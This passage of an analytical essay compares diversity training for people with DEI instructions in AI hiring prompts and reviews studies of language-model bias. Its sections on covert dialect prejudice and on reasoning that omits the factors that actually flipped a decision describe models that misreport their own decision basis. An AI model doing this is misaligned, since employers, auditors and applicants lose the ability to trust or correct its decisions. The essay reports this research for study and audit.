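A model processes whatever text the software sends, so the difference between mandatory and voluntary attendance has no counterpart in the model itself. Models do sometimes refuse particular requests, usually because developers trained them to avoid certain subjects, but refusing to choose between two candidates is not much like a manager skipping a workshop.

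The distinction does apply to the people who deploy the model. One firm may add a DEI instruction because its leaders want fairer hiring, and another because a client or a court settlement requires it. The first firm is probably more likely to test the instruction and fix any problems. If researchers compared firms with and without such instructions, they would have the same problem Kalev and Dobbin had with voluntary courses, because the firms that chose the instruction would differ in other ways too.

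Recruiters usually cannot remove the instruction from a central screening system, but a recruiter who pastes résumés into a chat window can delete it or argue with the model's assessment. A recruiter who resents the instruction could therefore still weaken its effect.

### General values without a procedure

Many courses tell trainees to value diversity without telling them what to do differently at work. Courses in which trainees set goals or planned specific actions had larger effects, although differences in measurement may explain part of this. DEI instructions often have the same weakness. The paragraph that Glazko and colleagues gave GPT-4 mentioned disability justice and fair hiring but did not explain how to weigh a disability-related award.

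General instructions to be neutral have a poor record with models. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) covers six studies in which researchers told models to be "neutral and unbiased" to see whether they would stop favouring themselves. The bias fell in one study, though most of it remained, and did not fall in the other five, despite large samples. Self-preference is a different bias from those in hiring, but a neutrality instruction also made little difference to the scores of Japanese résumés.

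More detail alone does not seem to solve the problem, since the average race gap in the Meta experiment was highest with the longest of the four texts. A set procedure may work better than a longer statement of principles. In the pronoun test by Sivakumar and colleagues, answering first with neutral placeholders helped Llama 3 8B far more than a plain debiasing instruction did, though the benefit was less clear in other models.

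Researchers have begun to borrow procedures directly from the psychology of prejudice. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) takes five strategies from the habit-breaking research of Devine and colleagues and tests three ways of teaching them to language models. Earlier projects borrowed one strategy at a time, such as taking another person's perspective or imagining contact with another group, and the paper describes their link to the psychological research as "largely thematic". The same criticism applies to premise 2 in its usual form. A prompt that mentions inclusion shares a theme with a diversity course, but that is not evidence that the two work, or fail, through the same process.

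Generic content in diversity training is therefore partly comparable to generic content in instructions for language models. A useful test would give one group of models a statement of values and another group a concrete procedure for scoring each job requirement, then compare their hiring decisions.

### Instructions for show

Some firms buy diversity training mainly to show that they have done something, and this motive applies almost equally to instructions because it depends on the firm. A paragraph in a prompt is even cheaper than a course, and a company can write it in a minute, mention it in its reports and never check whether it changed a decision. Rejected applicants might then find it harder to pursue complaints, as can happen when people assume that a firm with diversity training is fair. These fears are reasonable, but the experiments on models test the effects of instructions,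 not firms' reasons for writing them.

Unlike training, a DEI instruction written for show could still work. Employees can often tell when management doesn't care about a course, and managers may then ignore it. A model receives the same words whatever the employer's motive. The motive matters mainly after the instruction is in use, since an indifferent firm is less likely to notice that it has failed or over-corrected.

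New York City's Local Law 144, which Gerszberg and colleagues cite as a reason to study the subject, requires bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions. Such an audit is a better check on a symbolic instruction if it tests the exact prompt and model the firm uses.

### Fair words and unfair decisions

The closest parallel between people and models is that both can express fair views and still make biased decisions. After training, employees described their own behaviour more favourably than other measures did. Researchers have found a similar gap in language models, although most of the evidence concerns how developers train them rather than what employers write in prompts.

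Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, compared language models' associations with African Americans as a named group to their associations with African American English, a dialect many African Americans speak. The paper also appeared in *Nature* as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each with a translation into standard American English. They put each text into a prompt that never mentioned race, such as "A person who says … tends to be", and measured how likely the model was to continue with various adjectives.

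GPT-4 most strongly associated African Americans with words such as "intelligent" and "brilliant" when the prompt named them, but it associated speakers of African American English with words such as "suspicious" and "ignorant". Overall, the 12 models, which included older systems such as GPT-2, matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary criminal trials, the models convicted them 68.7% of the time, compared with 62.1% for speakers of standard English.

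Hofmann and colleagues tested whether training helped by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 with human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model towards preferred answers. On a scale from -2 to 2, associations with African Americans as a named group improved from -0.22 to 1.05. Associations with African American English went from -1.15 to -1.03, a change that could be due to chance.

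The researchers describe this as teaching models to hide their racism. The data also fit a simpler explanation, that developers worked on prompts that mention race openly and the improvement did not extend to prompts that only imply it. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback.

Hofmann and colleagues tested training that changes a model's weights, so their result does not show that an employer's instruction improves only the model's wording. Keita and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as a case in which fairness instructions hid bias.

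A later experiment, reported in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), did include a debiasing prompt. Three newer models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, rated the same kind of tweet pairs on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The bias against the dialect was larger when a model saw both versions together, as it might when ranking candidates, and larger still when the prompt named the dialects. The debiasing prompt reduced the bias in most cases, but its effect varied with the wording and from one run to the next. These results only partly fit the pessimistic argument, since the improvement, though unreliable, went beyond a change of tone.

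### Associations and choices between candidates

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared language models' words with their decisions in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They first confirmed that GPT-4 did well on ordinary bias tests. For example, when a question gave too little information to tell which person had done something, 98% of its answers correctly pointed this out.

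They then adapted the implicit association test. Instead of timing people's reactions, they gave a model a list of words and asked it to write one of two group names next to each. For gender and school subjects, the score is

bias = *g* + *b* − 1

where *g* is the share of the words paired with girls that are humanities subjects, and *b* is the share of those paired with boys that are science subjects. If the pairing ignores gender, the two shares add up to about 1 and the score is 0. The maximum is 1. In one example, five of the seven subjects that GPT-4 paired with girls were humanities and five of the seven it paired with boys were sciences, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In an example with the words "black" and "white", it paired every negative word with "black" and every positive word with "white", for a score of 1.

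Across eight models, the researchers found word associations that matched 19 of 21 stereotypes, including one about disability. They also asked the models to make decisions, for example to write short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. GPT-4 more often recommended the White candidate for the executive job. On average, the models' decisions disadvantaged the marginalised group, but this bias was weaker than in their word associations.

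The associations also helped to predict the decisions. In GPT-4, a one-point rise in the association score went with about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. However, the researchers put both tasks in the same prompt and matched their content, so GPT-4 may have continued the pattern of the word list it had just written. The link might be weaker in a real screening system, where no word list comes first.

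GPT-4 was also less biased when it made a yes-or-no decision about one person than when it had to divide two roles between two people. The results therefore do not show that a model would reject a qualified Black applicant outright. In later interview tests, several newer models slightly favoured Black candidates.

Asking a model to check its own work gave conflicting results. GPT-4 mostly failed to identify the bias when Bai and colleagues asked it to review its answers. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately identified the bias in its associations when asked whether it could be wrong. Identifying bias helps an applicant only if the decision also changes.

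### Reasons that leave out the real influence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and employers can inspect it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether that reasoning mentions the factors that change a decision. They used one language model to generate possible influences, such as gender or fluency in Spanish, and to create two versions of each application that differed in the influence being tested. They then looked for influences that significantly changed the decision but appeared as a reason in the tested model's written reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision flipped.

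In the hiring test, which used 1,336 inputs and a software-engineering job, gender had a hidden influence in five of seven models, as did race in five. These effects were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points, and all favoured women or candidates with Black-sounding names. QwQ-32B also favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, by 4 points, although the job did not require Spanish.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned such factors far more often. It mentioned one influence related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But a model can mention a candidate's likely ethnicity and still give it weight, so mentioning it doesn't make the decision fair.

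One weakness of the method is that a model generated the altered applications and may have changed more than the intended detail in some of them. Across hiring, lending and university admissions, only 67% of the reported influences had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. The researchers also use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, fair or not. Still, the hiring results agree with those of Karvonen and Marks, who used the same résumés.

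These results only partly support the argument from training. They confirm that what a model says about fairness, like what a person says, is poor evidence of how fairly it decides. But the hidden influence on models' decisions runs in the opposite direction from the one that diversity courses try to correct. An employer who assumed that a model was like a manager who sounds fair but privately prefers White men would add a DEI instruction, which could widen the gap. The comparison with a prejudiced manager fits better for disability, where audits still find an average penalty.

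In the experiment by Glazko and colleagues, the disability-justice instruction changed GPT-4's rankings as well as its explanations, though unevenly. This is also evidence against the idea that the pattern seen in training carries over directly to instructions.

### Why a biased model may be easier to correct

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who helped run the original audit with Black and White names, draws the opposite lesson from the record of training. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) compares that audit with a later study of an algorithm that American health systems used to decide which patients should get extra care. The algorithm rated Black patients as lower-risk than equally sick White patients. Correcting this would have more than doubled the number of Black patients who received extra help.

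The algorithm was biased because its designers had used health care spending as a measure of illness, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Once the researchers knew this, they and the manufacturer each built a prototype without the bias. The hiring audit, by contrast, had taken months of covert work and did not show which firms were at fault. Mullainathan adds that changing people's minds is hard, and that implicit bias training "appears to have a modest impact at best."

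Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues set out the legal side of this view in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019). People may lie about why they rejected an applicant, or may not know why. With an algorithm, an investigator can change one detail of an application to see whether the decision changes, and can examine the data and the goal its designers chose. They also argue that letting an algorithm use race sometimes helps. For example, if teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students from one group, an algorithm can learn that those students do better than their letters suggest only if it knows which students belong to the group.

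The optimism in both works depends on safeguards. Mullainathan calls for a well-funded regulator with trained auditors, and Kleinberg and colleagues want companies to store training data and other components and make them available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

Kleinberg and colleagues focus on algorithms that learn from past data to predict one outcome, such as a salesperson's revenue, and note that other kinds of algorithm need separate analysis. A general language model, by contrast, has no single hiring goal that an employer can inspect and replace, and the employer usually cannot see its training data.

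Mullainathan's argument applies well to finding bias in language models, but less well to fixing it. Researchers can still send a model thousands of matched résumés to find bias. But replacing health spending with a better measure removed a known cause of bias, whereas a DEI instruction leaves the cause in the model's weights and adds another influence. The internal editing that Karvonen and Marks tested is closer to the repair Mullainathan describes, and it was also more reliable than instructions.

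An employer can test an instruction before it affects any applicant, replace a bad one the same afternoon, and apply the best one to every applicant, which no firm can do with its managers. The weak record of training is therefore a poor reason to give up on correcting models, though it is a good reason not to trust the first instruction someone writes.

### What training research can still teach

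A more modest view is that the history of training can help researchers test instructions but not predict their results. Bai and colleagues take roughly this position. They borrowed two ideas from psychology, indirect measures and comparisons between candidates. But they caution against directly comparing people's scores on the implicit association test with models' scores on the version adapted for them, because the original measures reaction times and the adapted version uses written answers.

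On this view, researchers should judge instructions by the decisions that follow, as they should always have judged training courses. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose a measure that works for both. It would flag hiring decisions that favour one group over similarly qualified members of another, whatever the intent and whether or not anyone considered group membership. An employer could use it to compare recruiters with a model without settling whether either has a prejudice.

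A test for hiring bias needs to cover more than one kind of decision. In the résumé experiment by Keita and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave male versions higher salaries but recommended management jobs only slightly more often for men. Its written assessments used more words about warmth for women and fewer about drive and competence, mostly because the résumés themselves contained such words. Testing only the job recommendations would have revealed much less bias than testing salaries.

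The tests should also resemble the employer's own screening, with the real job description, the same number of openings, and both clear and close cases. Testing an instruction on ten short prompts is much the same mistake as measuring a training session's success with a questionnaire at the end.

Any sensible engineer would test a tool under realistic conditions, even without the analogy to diversity training. But employers bought diversity courses for decades without such tests, and it would be easy to repeat the mistake with an instruction that takes only a paragraph to write. The analogy works less well as a forecast, as the table shows.

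| What the analogy predicts | What experiments with models found |
|---|---|
| The effect is small | Mixed: a DEI instruction raised first-place rankings for résumés with disability items from 25% to 62% in GPT-4, but a neutrality instruction barely changed scores for Japanese résumés |
| The effect fades with time | No evidence of fading when the software resends the instruction; gaps varied with the employer, task and model |
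| Legal pressure causes a backlash | No sign of this in the Meta experiment, though other kinds of prompt have backfired in some models |
| Specific plans work better than general values | Uncertain: a longer equity statement did no better, but a set procedure helped one small model |
| Words improve more than decisions | Supported for developers' training of older models; the disability instruction changed both, unevenly |
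| Any remaining gap is against the disadvantaged group | Often true for disability; mostly the reverse for race and gender in recent interview tests |
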